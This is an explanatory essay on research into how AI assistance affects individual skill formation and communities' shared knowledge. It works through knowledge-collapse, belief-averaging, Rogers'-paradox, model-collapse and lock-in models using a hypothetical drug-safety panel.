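The contests may make people practise in ways that build skill, or they may select people who already practise that way. *When the Scaffold Stays On* favours the second explanation, because users who let AI do their practice would struggle to qualify. Under either explanation, the same tool was associated with slower progress in one group but not in the other.

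### How far the experiments reach

These studies don't show that using AI harms people's abilities in general, because most of them examined tasks on which unaided performance matters, such as school exams and professional contests. A student who can't do fractions without AI has failed to learn something her school set out to teach, but an office worker may lose nothing that she or her employer will miss if she can no longer write a routine letter unaided.

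Controlled studies can measure whether people are acquiring skills, but only on a small scale and over short periods. Shen and Tamkin's whole session took about an hour. Records of everyday AI use cover far more people over longer periods, but they show what people produce with AI using the skills they have, not what they have learned. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this the stock–formation gap, and accordingly doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning across society.

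Most of the AI systems in these studies are much less capable than today's. Newer systems might teach better, but they can also do more of the user's work. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm from AI agents that write programs with little human involvement, because even typing a question made some participants think about the task. There is little evidence yet that a model's age matters much. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that combined earlier studies, found that results did not differ significantly by ChatGPT version or by how long students used it.

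### Would it matter if the AI were always there?

People have given up many skills to machines without much regret. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, and most manage well with satellite navigation. If the panel's AI is always available and right 95% of the time, how well its members would do alone may seem unimportant.

Liu and colleagues reply that people need simple skills to learn harder ones. A person may never have to add fractions by hand, but she will struggle to learn algebra if she can't. This concern applies most to students and new panel members, and less to a toxicologist who learned the basics thirty years ago.

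An AI that is always available is still sometimes wrong, and anyone who can't do any part of the task may be unable to notice its errors. Shen and Tamkin make this argument about programming, where the people who check AI-written code need to understand it.

Even a modest loss of accuracy among the five people on the panel would matter. If each person is right 70% of the time, their unanimous dissents correct 84 of the AI's errors in 10,000 questions and overturn 23 of its right answers. At 60%, they would correct 39 errors and overturn 97 right answers. Once each person's accuracy falls below about 64%, the panel would be more accurate if it ignored the human votes.

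The panel might not notice the loss from its results. If it stopped counting the human votes, its overall accuracy would fall only from 95.6% to 95%. But voting would no longer correct any of the AI's errors. If the supplier withdrew the AI, a majority vote of the five people would be right 68% of the time instead of 84%.

This doesn't mean people should preserve every skill, because checking an answer doesn't always take the same skills as producing it. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering exact commands to matter less than understanding what a program does. And if the AI became accurate enough, the human votes would add nothing even if the members kept all their skills. The pharmacist who saw patients crushing their tablets could still correct the AI, but only if she knew enough pharmacology to realise that crushing a slow-release tablet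 matters.

A panel deciding which skills to keep could start by asking how else it would discover the AI's mistakes. It may not matter much if members forget how to convert doses between units, because a pharmacy's software will probably reject a prescription with the wrong units the same day. But they need to remember how to read liver test results, because if the AI misreads early signs of damage, there may be no other warning for years.

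## Can a group lose knowledge while its decisions improve?

A group can lose knowledge even if none of its members loses a skill, because someone has to keep producing the knowledge they share. The drug-safety panel depends on doctors who work out why a patient reacted badly to a drug and tell others. If an AI tells each doctor how to treat her patient, her decisions may improve, but she has less reason to look for the cause of the reaction, so the panel learns less about the drug.

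In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use a mathematical model to show how AI advice can improve today's decisions while eroding the knowledge that later decisions need. Under some conditions in the model, this knowledge eventually disappears. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its result is a theoretical possibility. Whether it applies to a real group depends largely on how well the model's assumptions fit that group.

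### Two kinds of knowledge

General knowledge, such as the dose at which a drug usually damages the liver, is useful to a whole community. Context-specific knowledge, such as how well a particular patient tolerates the drug, is about one case. In the model, general knowledge may have some value by itself, but context-specific knowledge has none. A doctor gains nothing from knowing that her patient tolerates 10% less of the drug than most people if she doesn't know how much most people tolerate.

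A doctor who works hard on a case learns about her patient, which helps her directly, and learns a little about the drug, which mostly helps other people. Her contribution to knowledge about the drug is also too small to change what the community knows, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work. Economists call such an effect on others an externality.

In each period of the model, new people face new cases. Each person estimates one number about the world in general and one about her own case, and an estimate counts as right if it is within one unit of the truth. Acemoglu and colleagues measure knowledge as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. An estimate with precision *τ* is right with probability

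G(*τ*) = 2Φ(√*τ*) − 1,

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. A precision of 1 makes an estimate right 68% of the time, and a precision of 4 makes it right 95% of the time.

The table defines the other symbols and gives the values for a worked example. The values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
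|---|---|---|
| *e* | One person's effort on her own case | Worked out below |
| *X* | Precision of the community's general knowledge | 1 at the start |
| *Y* | Precision of one person's knowledge of her own case | Worked out below |
| τ_A | Precision of the AI's advice about her case | 0, 1 or 3 |
| σ² | How much cases differ from one another | 1 |
| λ_I | How much a unit of effort adds to *Y* | 1 |
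| *E* | Total effort of everyone who pools their knowledge | Included in the next row |
| λ_G | How much a unit of total effort adds to general knowledge | λ_G·*E* = 10*e* |
| Σ² | How much the general facts change each period | 0.5 |
| *α* | How steeply the cost of effort rises | 2 |
| Δ_G | Value of being right about the general fact alone | 0 |
| Δ_X | Extra value of being right about both | 1 |

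### How much effort people make

What a person knows about her own case comes from what she knew about such cases beforehand, her effort and the AI:

*Y* = 1/σ² + λ_I·*e* + τ_A.

Her expected payoff is the value of being right minus the cost of her effort:

Δ_G·G(*X*) + Δ_X·G(*X*)·G(*Y*) − *e*^*α*/*α*.

She increases her effort until the benefit of a little more just equals its cost. This gives the first-order condition

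Δ_X·λ_I·G(*X*)·g(*Y*) = *e*^(*α* − 1),

where g(*Y*) is the rate at which G(*Y*) rises as *Y* increases. It equals φ(√*Y*)/√*Y*, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve.

General knowledge and effort are complements. A larger *X* raises G(*X*), which multiplies the benefit of effort, so people who know more about drugs in general gain more from studying their own patients. But the AI's advice is a substitute for effort. A larger τ_A raises *Y*, and g falls as *Y* rises, because someone who is already 95% likely to be right about her patient gains little from more effort.

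General knowledge then changes according to

1/*X*_next = 1/(*X* + λ_G·*E*) + Σ².

People's efforts add λ_G·*E* to the precision they inherited. The world then changes, as new drugs and diseases appear, which adds Σ² to the variance of the community's beliefs. Old knowledge therefore loses value unless people keep renewing it.

### A worked example

With the values in the table, the first-order condition becomes

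*e* = 0.683·g(1 + *e* + τ_A).

Without AI, a person's effort is about 0.144, which makes *Y* 1.144. She is then right about her own case 72% of the time, about the general fact 68% of the time, and about both 49% of the time. With an AI with τ_A = 3, her effort falls to 0.018, but she is right about her own case 95% of the time, so she gets both right 65% of the time.

Because people make less effort when they have the AI, the next group of people starts the next period with less general knowledge. Without the AI, people's efforts raise general precision from 1 to 2.44, and changes in the world then lower it to 1.10. With the AI, their efforts raise it only to 1.18, and it then falls to 0.74. The next group will be right about the general fact 61% of the time with the AI, compared with 71% without it.

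| AI precision, τ_A | Effort now | Decisions right now | Knowledge next period | Knowledge in the long run | Decisions right in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.144 | 49% | 1.10 | 1.14 | 51% |
| 1 | 0.067 | 58% | 0.91 | 0.85 | 55% |
| 3 | 0.018 | 65% | 0.74 | 0.45 | 48% |

The long-run columns show the steady state, the point at which repeating the calculation no longer changes the results. The most accurate AI leads to the best decisions now but the worst in the long run. Long-run decisions are best when the AI's precision is about 1.

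Suppose a community without AI has settled at getting 51% of its decisions right, and then adopts the AI with a precision of 3. In the first period, 68% of its decisions are right. That share falls to 60%, 55% and 53% over the next three periods, is back to about 51% in the fifth, and eventually settles at 48%. Anyone who evaluated the AI during the first few periods would conclude that it had helped.

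Each person in this community has good reason to use the AI. At the final steady state, a person who gave it up would be right only about 35% of the time, because she would still have only the community's poor general knowledge to rely on. Yet the community would be better off if it had never adopted the AI.

### When does knowledge collapse?

In this example, a more accurate AI reduces the community's general knowledge but never eliminates it. Acemoglu and colleagues use "knowledge collapse" to mean a steady state in which the community has no general knowledge. A community falls into that state only if people cut their effort sharply when the reward for it falls.

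The elasticity of effort, 1/(*α* − 1), is the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. It is 1 in the example, but collapse can become a trap only if it is above 4, which means *α* is below 1.25.

This threshold comes from what happens when *X* is very small. Changes in the world then remove about Σ²·*X*² of precision each period, so people must add an amount proportional to *X*² to keep precision steady. G(*X*) is roughly proportional to √*X* when *X* is this small, so by the first-order condition people choose effort proportional to *X*^(1/(2(*α* − 1))). If *α* is below 1.25, this exponent is greater than 2, so as knowledge shrinks, effort shrinks faster than the amount needed to maintain that knowledge.

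A community like this can have three steady states: a high one with a lot of general knowledge, one with none, and an unstable one in between. If the community starts above the unstable state, it moves towards the high one, but if it starts below, knowledge and effort shrink together towards zero. A more accurate AI lowers the high state and raises the unstable one until the two meet and disappear. If the AI's accuracy increases past that point, knowledge collapses wherever the community starts.

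This loss can be abrupt. If *α* is changed to 1.2, people make far smaller efforts, so let λ_G·*E* be 100,000*e*. Long-run knowledge is then about 1.89 without AI. It is 1.18 with an AI precision of 0.5 and 0.85 with 0.6, provided the community starts with more than about 0.09. Above a precision of about 0.68, the only steady state is zero. An AI with that precision is not especially capable, since someone who relied on it entirely would be right about her own case only about 80% of the time.

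The collapse is gradual. Even if everyone stopped making any effort, 1/*X* would rise by only Σ² each period. With Σ² at 0.5, knowledge would take 18 periods to fall from 1 to 0.1, though a period has no set length in years in the model. A community would have time to notice the collapse if it measured its general knowledge as well as its decisions. But if it waited too long, even removing the AI might not help, because its knowledge could have fallen below the middle steady state of a community with no AI.

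### Pool more knowledge or limit the AI?

Under a mild condition on how much cases vary, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a single level of AI accuracy, possibly zero, is best for long-run welfare, which accounts for the burden of effort as well as the quality of decisions. More accurate advice does more good than harm up to that level. Beyond it, people already know so much about their own cases that better advice adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage because less is left.

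Better pooling of what people learn has no such drawback. In the model, a larger community that shares its knowledge always has higher long-run welfare and can tolerate a more accurate AI before collapse. In the first worked example, doubling the effect of pooled effort from 10*e* to 20*e* raises long-run success with the most accurate AI from 48% to 55%. The MIT Stone Center, which published the working paper, gives public forums, professional networks and open repositories as examples of pooling. For the drug-safety panel, pooling could mean a shared register where doctors can read what others have learned.

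Pooling knowledge can't offset increases in AI accuracy indefinitely. In very large communities, the AI accuracy that triggers collapse grows only with the logarithm of the community's size, so a community must square its size to tolerate twice the accuracy.

The other remedy is to make the AI's advice less accurate by adding random noise to it. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a two-phase policy for communities whose general knowledge is at risk of collapse. A regulator would first suppress the AI's advice completely, so that people had to learn for themselves, until general knowledge had recovered enough to sustain itself. The regulator would then allow advice again, but only up to the level of accuracy that is best in the long run. A community with enough general knowledge could skip the first phase.

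This policy is the best available only when judged by long-run average welfare, which gives no weight to losses during any finite period, however long. In the first worked example, withholding the AI would immediately lower the share of right decisions from 65% to 49%. If these were decisions about medicines, the policy would harm current patients to benefit later ones.

The cap would also be easy to set wrongly. In very large communities at risk of collapse, the best accuracy approaches 1/*α* of the accuracy that triggers collapse. With *α* below 1.25, the best accuracy is more than 80% of the trigger level, so a regulator who set the cap 25% too high would cause a collapse.

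A cap may not be enforceable anyway. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, a critique of the model, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) argue that no company has a reason to make its own product worse, and that one that did so alone would lose out to competitors. Countries would have to agree on a limit, define accuracy well enough to regulate it and check one another's compliance. Kallel and El Louadi allow that limits might work within single professions, some of which already restrict how people may give advice. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer adds that the United States and, to a lesser extent, the United Kingdom specialise in selling the kind of information that AI makes more valuable, so the reforms would reduce their economic power.

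Both critiques favor strengthening the institutions that check and share knowledge, such as universities and public agencies. A country or a profession can do this without waiting for an international agreement or depriving patients of good advice.

### Could AI produce the general knowledge?

In the basic model, AI contributes nothing to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi call this the model's most vulnerable assumption and give AlphaFold as a counterexample. AlphaFold is an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists everywhere can use its predictions.

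Acemoglu and colleagues consider this possibility in an extension on synthetic data, meaning data that AI systems generate without relying on human learning. They add a fixed amount τ_syn to general knowledge in each period:

1/*X*_next = 1/(*X* + λ_G·*E* + τ_syn) + Σ².

Knowledge then can't fall to zero, because something always replenishes it. But more accurate advice about individual cases still reduces people's effort and leaves the community with less general knowledge than it would otherwise have. The researchers therefore conclude that their main results hold as long as synthetic data can't fully replace what people learn.

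This holds for the direction of the effect, but its size changes a great deal. In the first worked example, people without AI add about 1.5 to general precision each period in the long run. When the AI's advice has a precision of 3, they add only 0.13, and long-run success falls to 48%. If the AI also added 0.05 each period, about a thirtieth of what people add without AI, success would return to 51%, the level without AI. If it added 0.5, success would reach 62%. These figures depend on the values chosen, but a fairly small contribution from AI can reverse the conclusion that the community is worse off.

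How much AI can contribute probably depends on the field. Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to work best where a machine can check the answer, as in board games and formal proofs. Testing whether a new tablet damages the liver requires patients and time. An AI with access to hospital records might still find patterns no doctor had noticed, but only if someone had followed up the patients and recorded what happened.

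AI could also help people share what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's rough notes into a case report. Acemoglu and colleagues model this by letting the size of the pool grow exponentially with the AI's accuracy. Unless that growth is fast enough, general knowledge still shrinks towards zero as accuracy increases without limit. This result concerns the extreme case, so we can't tell from it whether today's systems add more to general knowledge by helping people share than they take away by discouraging effort.

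The model also assumes that the AI supplies information about the individual patient and the person must supply the general knowledge needed to use its advice. This assumption matters more when the AI is much more capable than the people. But the panel's AI answers the whole question, and a doctor who reads "do not give this patient this drug" can act on it without knowing any pharmacology. If the AI can keep its own general knowledge up to date, the group's decisions could stay good while the people in it came to know almost nothing. The group would then be less able to recover from errors, because nobody could tell when the AI's knowledge had gone out of date.

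Kallel and El Louadi also describe a loop in which AI advice gets worse as general knowledge declines, because AI systems learn from what people know. They call this the model's most distinctive prediction, but the formal model doesn't include it. In the formal model, the quality of AI advice, τ_A, stays fixed, and accurate advice becomes less useful because people lack the general knowledge to apply it. Steady AI performance therefore wouldn't refute the model, though real systems may well get worse if they learn from beliefs they have helped to shape.

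### Would people really stop learning?

Whether a community can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate. An elasticity above 4 means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut learning by more than a third. Kallel and El Louadi think this unlikely for doctors, lawyers and engineers, who have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability for their mistakes. Acemoglu and colleagues also say that professional standards, such as minimum years of medical training, make effort less elastic. Such a high elasticity may be more plausible where nobody checks how much people learn and they have no other reason to learn.

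A low elasticity rules out the trap, but the decline can still happen. In the first worked example, the elasticity is only 1, yet people with the most accurate AI make worse decisions in the long run than they would without it.

People may also put the time they save into other work. A doctor who no longer has to work through routine cases could study unusual ones, which probably teach the community more. The basic model excludes this because people can only put effort into their own cases. An extension lets them choose between learning about their own cases and learning about the world, and the main results hold unless people can separate the two completely. But even in this extension, people have no private reason to add to general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi argue that the central mechanism would fail if people regularly moved their effort to work that others can learn from.

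Some people already have such a reason. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that everyone in the model is alike and gains only from solving their own case. Real communities include senior experts who teach and maintain standards because they care about their reputations or the people who depend on them. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in human evolution lived past their childbearing years and helped younger relatives survive. AI advice about individual cases doesn't remove these experts' reasons for doing this work.

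Robbins points out that such experts would have the same mathematical effect as synthetic data, because they add to general knowledge in every period and so it cannot settle at zero. By the arithmetic above, even a small group of them could make a large difference. But today's senior toxicologists learned by working through thousands of cases when they were young. If AI leads young doctors to work through far fewer, as the experiments on learners suggest it could, in thirty years there may be too few experts to replace them. Robbins's argument therefore holds only if a community keeps training such people, which may mean paying them to learn things the AI already knows.

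Kallel and El Louadi also recall earlier alarms about writing, printing and the internet, such as Socrates' warning in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful. They treat the failure of such predictions as a reason to be cautious about new ones, but accept that AI differs from earlier tools because it replaces reasoning itself, while writing mainly stored the results of reasoning.

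### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

The best evidence that people are already contributing less to shared knowledge comes from two websites. One is Stack Overflow, where programmers publicly ask and answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a 2024 study in which del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, relative to comparable sites and to regions with restricted access to ChatGPT. This comparison makes a general decline in such websites a less likely explanation.

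Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 study of Wikipedia by Lyu and others, including Acemoglu and Ozdaglar. It found that people read and wrote less on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an encyclopedia. Comparing topics again helps separate ChatGPT's effect from a general loss of interest in Wikipedia, which should affect all topics.

Both findings fit the model. A programmer who asks on Stack Overflow gets an answer that thousands of others can read later, while one who asks ChatGPT usually gets an answer that only she sees. But a count of questions doesn't measure knowledge. Little was lost if most of the missing questions were beginners' questions that the site had already answered many times, but a fall of a quarter could matter a great deal if some were about rare faults that nobody had explained before.

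The counts also don't show whether people are thinking less or only thinking less in public. Kallel and El Louadi note that the same reasoning may have moved to private chats and companies' internal pages. This difference matters a lot to the individual programmer but less to everyone else, because reasoning that others can't read adds little to general knowledge, however good it is. If the reasoning has moved, then in the model's terms people are still making the effort, but the pool that shares the results has shrunk.

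Neither study shows that decisions have become worse, or that a community has come close to collapse. The MIT Stone Center calls the evidence "suggestive". Kallel and El Louadi propose estimating the elasticity of effort by comparing teams or firms that adopt AI at different times and tracking what their members contribute to shared repositories. They acknowledge that this would capture only how visible contributions respond in the short run, whereas collapse depends on how much effort people make after habits and institutions have adapted.

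The drug-safety panel could start with a simpler measure by counting how many reports of unexpected reactions doctors send in each year, and how many of those include an attempt to explain the cause. If explanations became rarer after hospitals adopted the AI, while the number of patients treated stayed the same, the panel would have an early warning, possibly years before its rulings got worse. Explanations could also become rarer because the AI was preventing reactions, so the panel would need to check a sample of patients to see whether reactions had declined too.

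## What happens when AI learns from beliefs it has shaped?

Doctors may keep sending reports to the panel but add little to what it knows if much of what they write comes from the AI. Hospitals have already copied the panel's false January ruling on heart rhythm into their guidelines. If the supplier trains next year's version of the AI on those guidelines, the training data will contain the same mistake dozens of times, in documents that look like independent sources. In the knowledge-collapse model, people learn less because the AI's advice is so good, whereas the problem here is that people and AI learn from each other and can mistake an old belief for new evidence.

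Researchers have modelled this loop in several ways, and their models don't all support the same advice. In one model, retraining an AI slowly makes it safer, but in another, retraining it too rarely does harm.

### Averaging one another's beliefs

Many of these models build on DeGroot's 1974 model, in which each person repeatedly replaces her belief with a weighted average of her own and other people's. Suppose three panel members estimate how many patients in a thousand a drug harms, each using the records of a different but equally large group of patients. Ana estimates 2, Ben 8 and Chloe 5. Ana and Chloe each give half the weight to their own estimate and half to Ben's. Ben gives half to his own and a quarter each to Ana's and Chloe's.

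| Round | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 5.75 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 5.38 | 5.75 | 6.13 |
| 3 | 5.56 | 5.75 | 5.94 |
| Long run | 5.75 | 5.75 | 5.75 |

All three end up at 5.75. Their evidence was equally good, so the best estimate was the simple average, 5. The group missed it because Ana and Chloe both listen to Ben, which gives his records half the weight in the final belief and theirs a quarter each.

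Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, add an AI that trains on everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back. In each round, the AI's output *a* and person *i*'s belief *pᵢ* change according to

*a*(*t* + 1) = *ρ*·*a*(*t*) + (1 − *ρ*)·Σ *αᵢpᵢ*(*t*),

*pᵢ*(*t* + 1) = (1 − *βᵢ*)·Σ *Tᵢⱼpⱼ*(*t*) + *βᵢ*·*a*(*t*).

Person *i* gives weight *Tᵢⱼ* to person *j* and relies on the AI to degree *βᵢ*. The training weight *αᵢ* is person *i*'s share of the AI's training data. The AI updates slowly if *ρ* is close to 1 and quickly if *ρ* is close to 0. The AI's first output summarises people's initial beliefs. Everyone eventually agrees, and the learning gap is the distance between the belief they settle on and the simple average of all the original evidence. Without an AI, the three members' learning gap is 0.75.

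Suppose an AI now trains equally on all three members, and each member gives its output a weight of 20%. If the AI updates slowly (*ρ* = 0.9), they settle on 5.25, a gap of only 0.25. If it updates quickly (*ρ* = 0.1), they settle on 5.61, a gap of 0.61. The slow AI keeps repeating its first summary, which dates from before Ben influenced the others. The fast AI soon repeats the members' current beliefs, which already give too much weight to Ben's records.

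Slow updating helps here only because the training data are balanced. If 80% of the data came from Ben, the members would settle on 6.65 with the slow AI and 6.00 with the fast one. Both are worse than 5.75.

### Why fast updating is fragile

An AI supplier seldom knows who listens to whom, or how much each group relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether some choice of training weights would shrink the learning gap in every plausible setting. They study a larger and a smaller group, whose members mostly listen to their own group. They prove that some range of training weights works in every setting if the AI updates more slowly than a threshold speed, but that no range does if it updates faster.

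A calculation with their equations shows how a fast AI can fail. Suppose there are twice as many hospital doctors as community pharmacists, and people are five times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. Everyone's evidence is equally good, so the doctors' evidence should have 66.7% of the weight in the final belief. The AI trains on the two groups in proportion to their size.

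| Reliance on the AI | Doctors' weight, fast AI (*ρ* = 0.1) | Doctors' weight, slow AI (*ρ* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 75.9% | 75.9% |
| Everyone gives it 30% | 71.3% | 68.2% |
| Doctors give it 10%, pharmacists 50% | 76.8% | 71.0% |

The fast AI helps if both groups rely on it equally. If the pharmacists rely on it much more than the doctors do, the community ends up slightly worse off than with no AI. This happens because the pharmacists replace half of what they would have heard with a summary of mostly doctors' views, while the doctors hardly hear the pharmacists' evidence. The slow AI helps in both cases.

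The supplier can't always correct this by training more on the pharmacists. Acemoglu and colleagues show that when people rely on the AI only a little, favouring the smaller group helps at moderate levels of segregation, but overcorrects when the groups mix freely and widens the gap when they hardly mix.

Under the threshold result's strict test, training weights fail if they do harm in even one of the allowed settings, including those where one group follows the AI almost completely and the other ignores it. The proof also allows for extreme segregation, up to at least forty times as many links within groups as between them in this example, although the researchers say this condition isn't necessary. A supplier who measured how much each group relied on the AI could do better than the theorem suggests.

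### One AI or several?

The second main result compares a global AI with local ones that each cover one topic. Suppose only the doctors have evidence about a drug's effect on heart rhythm, and only the pharmacists have evidence about how patients take their tablets. In the model, people who know nothing about a topic start with a belief of 0, and the right answer is 1. The final belief about a topic therefore equals the weight that the informed group's evidence receives.

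A global AI uses the same training weights for both topics. If the doctors' evidence gets 76% of the weight on heart rhythm, the pharmacists' evidence gets 24% on tablets, so the learning gaps are 0.24 for heart rhythm and 0.76 for tablets. Whatever the weights, the two gaps add up to 1, as they do with no AI. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that both gaps are smaller than with no AI when each topic has a local AI that trains only on the informed group and has more influence there than elsewhere. The local gaps therefore add up to less than 1, so replacing the local AIs with a global one must worsen learning on at least one topic.

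This result depends on two assumptions that may not fit a capable AI. First, the model counts the zeros of people who know nothing about a topic as opinions, whereas such people would normally say they don't know. Second, the model assumes that the AI doesn't vary whom it trusts by topic, but a large AI could learn to trust pharmacists about tablets and doctors about heart rhythm. It would then behave like several of the model's local AIs, even if a single company ran it.

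### Why cheap copying may not help

In DeGroot's model, all the evidence arrives at the start. Usually, though, the world changes, so someone has to keep collecting evidence. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in 1988 that when people can copy others instead of finding out for themselves, the population may end up no more successful than if nobody could copy, a result known as Rogers' paradox.

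*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) models a population in which people either find out facts for themselves or ask an AI that trains on what everyone writes. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, and 5% of facts change between one version of the AI and the next. People who find out for themselves always get the right answer but use up 0.3 in doing so, which leaves them with 0.7. If half the population does this, the AI is right about 90% of the time. Asking it takes almost no effort, so more people start asking. Less new knowledge then reaches the AI, and its accuracy falls. The shift stops when only 12% of people still find out for themselves. The AI is then right 70% of the time, and everyone earns 0.7, the same as they would without it.

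*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) found the same pattern in simulations. People could learn for themselves, copy a random person or copy an AI whose success rate always matched the population's average. Average success settled at 0.58 with or without the AI, even when copying the AI was relatively easier. Blocking access to the AI whenever people would do better alone greatly reduced their reliance on it, but didn't change the long-run average.

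The average did rise when people asked the AI first and then, if its answer turned out wrong, found out for themselves. If the AI and the person would each succeed 60% of the time, people end up with the right answer 84% of the time (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). They also gain new knowledge exactly where the AI lacks it, so the AI then learns from a better-informed population. The gain was smaller when the world changed very fast.

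Relearning helps only if people notice that the answer is wrong, and checking takes effort. In Le's version, if that effort is set at 0.05, everyone's payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.93, and people have a reason to keep checking. If it is set above 0.21, the paradox returns.

The strict form of the paradox also depends on everyone facing the same cost of learning. When Le let that cost vary between 0 and 0.6, and let the AI write 30% of the text it would later train on, the average payoff with the AI was 0.84 instead of 0.70. The gains went to the people with the highest learning costs.

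The AI in these versions learns only from people. When Collins and colleagues let it learn directly from the world, and it could do so easily and reliably, the population's knowledge improved substantially. When its conclusions were often wrong, the population did worse unless people checked its answers. The drug-safety panel's AI is far more accurate than the people on the panel, so it does more than average their views. But it still depends on doctors and patients to report what happened after someone took a new tablet, so the paradox could apply to that part of its knowledge.

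Collins and colleagues also simulated a loop in which each use of the AI cut a person's chance of learning alone by a tenth. Seven uses would cut that chance by more than half. The population's knowledge settled at a lower level than without this loss of skill. It stayed high if people could also copy one another, even with a larger penalty than for using the AI, because over time they turned away from the AI.

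Their simulations also complicate the case for slow updating, because an AI that updated too rarely lowered the population's success, especially when the world changed quickly. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the facts never change and nobody collects new evidence, so an old summary can't go out of date. Slow updating may therefore suit a question like how the liver breaks down a drug, but not one like whether a tablet is safe after its manufacturer changes the coating.

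### Copies of copies

An AI can also learn from text that an earlier AI wrote, without any person in between. Training AI systems on the output of earlier ones makes them lose knowledge over the generations, starting with rare knowledge. Researchers call this model collapse. Le distinguishes two causes. Copying may lose something that is still true, such as a rare side effect that drops out of the text, or it may faithfully preserve something that has stopped being true. If *q* is the share of facts an AI knows, both causes appear in one equation:

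*q*(next) = *φ* + (1 − *φ*)·*σ*·(1 − *u*)·*q*.

In each generation, new human text supplies a share *φ* of the facts, copying preserves a share *σ* of what the AI already knew of the rest, and a share *u* of facts changes. If *φ* is 0.3 and *σ* is 0.9, the share of facts the AI knows settles at 81% if no facts change, and at 69% if a tenth of them change in each generation.

Le tested the first cause by training simple word-prediction programs on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* for twelve generations. When each generation learned only from the previous one's output, a fifth of the rare words remained in the training text. With 30% new human text in each generation, three quarters remained, and keeping all past text preserved all of them. Random sampling alone predicted these losses almost exactly. Rare words disappear because a word that occurs only once or twice may by chance be missing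 from the next sample.

To study the second cause, Le used a small language model and 2,000 fictional people, each living in a city. Some people moved between generations of the model, and 30% of the training text was new. Models that carried on from the previous generation's training retained more information, both correct and outdated, than models that started afresh from the same original each time. When 40% of people moved each time, the models that carried on named a person's former city in 21% of cases, compared with 8% for those that started afresh. When nobody moved, the models that carried on named the correct city for about 65% of people, compared with about 19% for those that started afresh.

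In another test, keeping the half of the AI-written text to which the model assigned the highest probability left 5% of the rare words, while keeping a random half left 57%. Such a filter removes unusual text whether or not it is true. It could remove a report of a rare liver reaction, so a useful filter has to check text against the world, not only against other text.

Le's largest language model has 125 million parameters (numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than current commercial systems have. Developers can also keep old human-written text, which would protect rare knowledge, but an AI can't learn from that text which facts have since changed.

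### Can a false belief lock in?

The copied facts in Le's experiments had at least once been true, but Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that the loop between people and AI can also fix a population on a false belief and make it too confident to change. In their mathematical model, people and an AI estimate a quantity as new measurements keep arriving. The AI combines everyone's reports into a summary, and each person combines that summary with her own measurements. She double-counts her own evidence because it returns to her in the AI's summary and she treats it as someone else's.

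Let *N* be the number of members including the AI. *λ*₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated evidence, and *λ*₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking it at face value. One trip to the AI and back multiplies the repeated evidence by

(*N* − 1)·*λ*₁·*λ*₂.

If this is below 1, the repetitions fade and the group reaches the truth. If it is above 1, they grow exponentially and new measurements can never outweigh them, so the group has no chance of settling on exactly the true value. For the drug-safety panel's five people and one AI, about 45% trust in each direction is enough to reach 1. For 100 people, 10% is enough, although Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust each report less as the group grows.

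Missing the exact value may not matter much. In these equations, each measurement counts for less than the one before it. When trust is just above the threshold, the weight of later measurements declines slowly, so the group still averages many of them and can end up close to the truth. When trust is very strong, the first few measurements decide the outcome.

Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 Nano, consulted an authority that secretly drew its views from them. On all four topics, which came from an online debating forum, the group ended near one extreme. But the topics were matters of opinion, and the agents received no new evidence that could have changed their views. AI agents also tend to conform to one another, so people might not behave the same way.

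The researchers then searched WildChat, a year of conversations between 167,062 users and OpenAI's chatbots, for signs of lock-in. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes they had data for. An analysis of individual heavy users found results in the same direction on all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

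Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. Even a real loss of variety would not show that people had settled on something false, because people's views also become less varied when they learn the truth.

### A web that people and AI write together

*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (Nettasinghe and Zhao, 2026) combines several of these loops in one model of an online archive such as Wikipedia. The model's five variables are the archive's size, its quality, the AI's skill, people's skill and the number of questions people ask the AI. People and the AI both add to the archive and learn from it, and moderators keep out some of the AI's text. As people become less skilled, they ask the AI more questions.

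In simulations, the archive and people's skill both grow if people write most of the text and learn mostly from the archive. If the AI writes most of the text and people learn mostly from the AI, everything except the number of questions declines. The system can also swing up and down. With a weak gate, a small fall in human skill leads people to ask many more questions. Their feedback briefly improves the AI, but its extra text lowers the archive's quality, and people's skill falls again.

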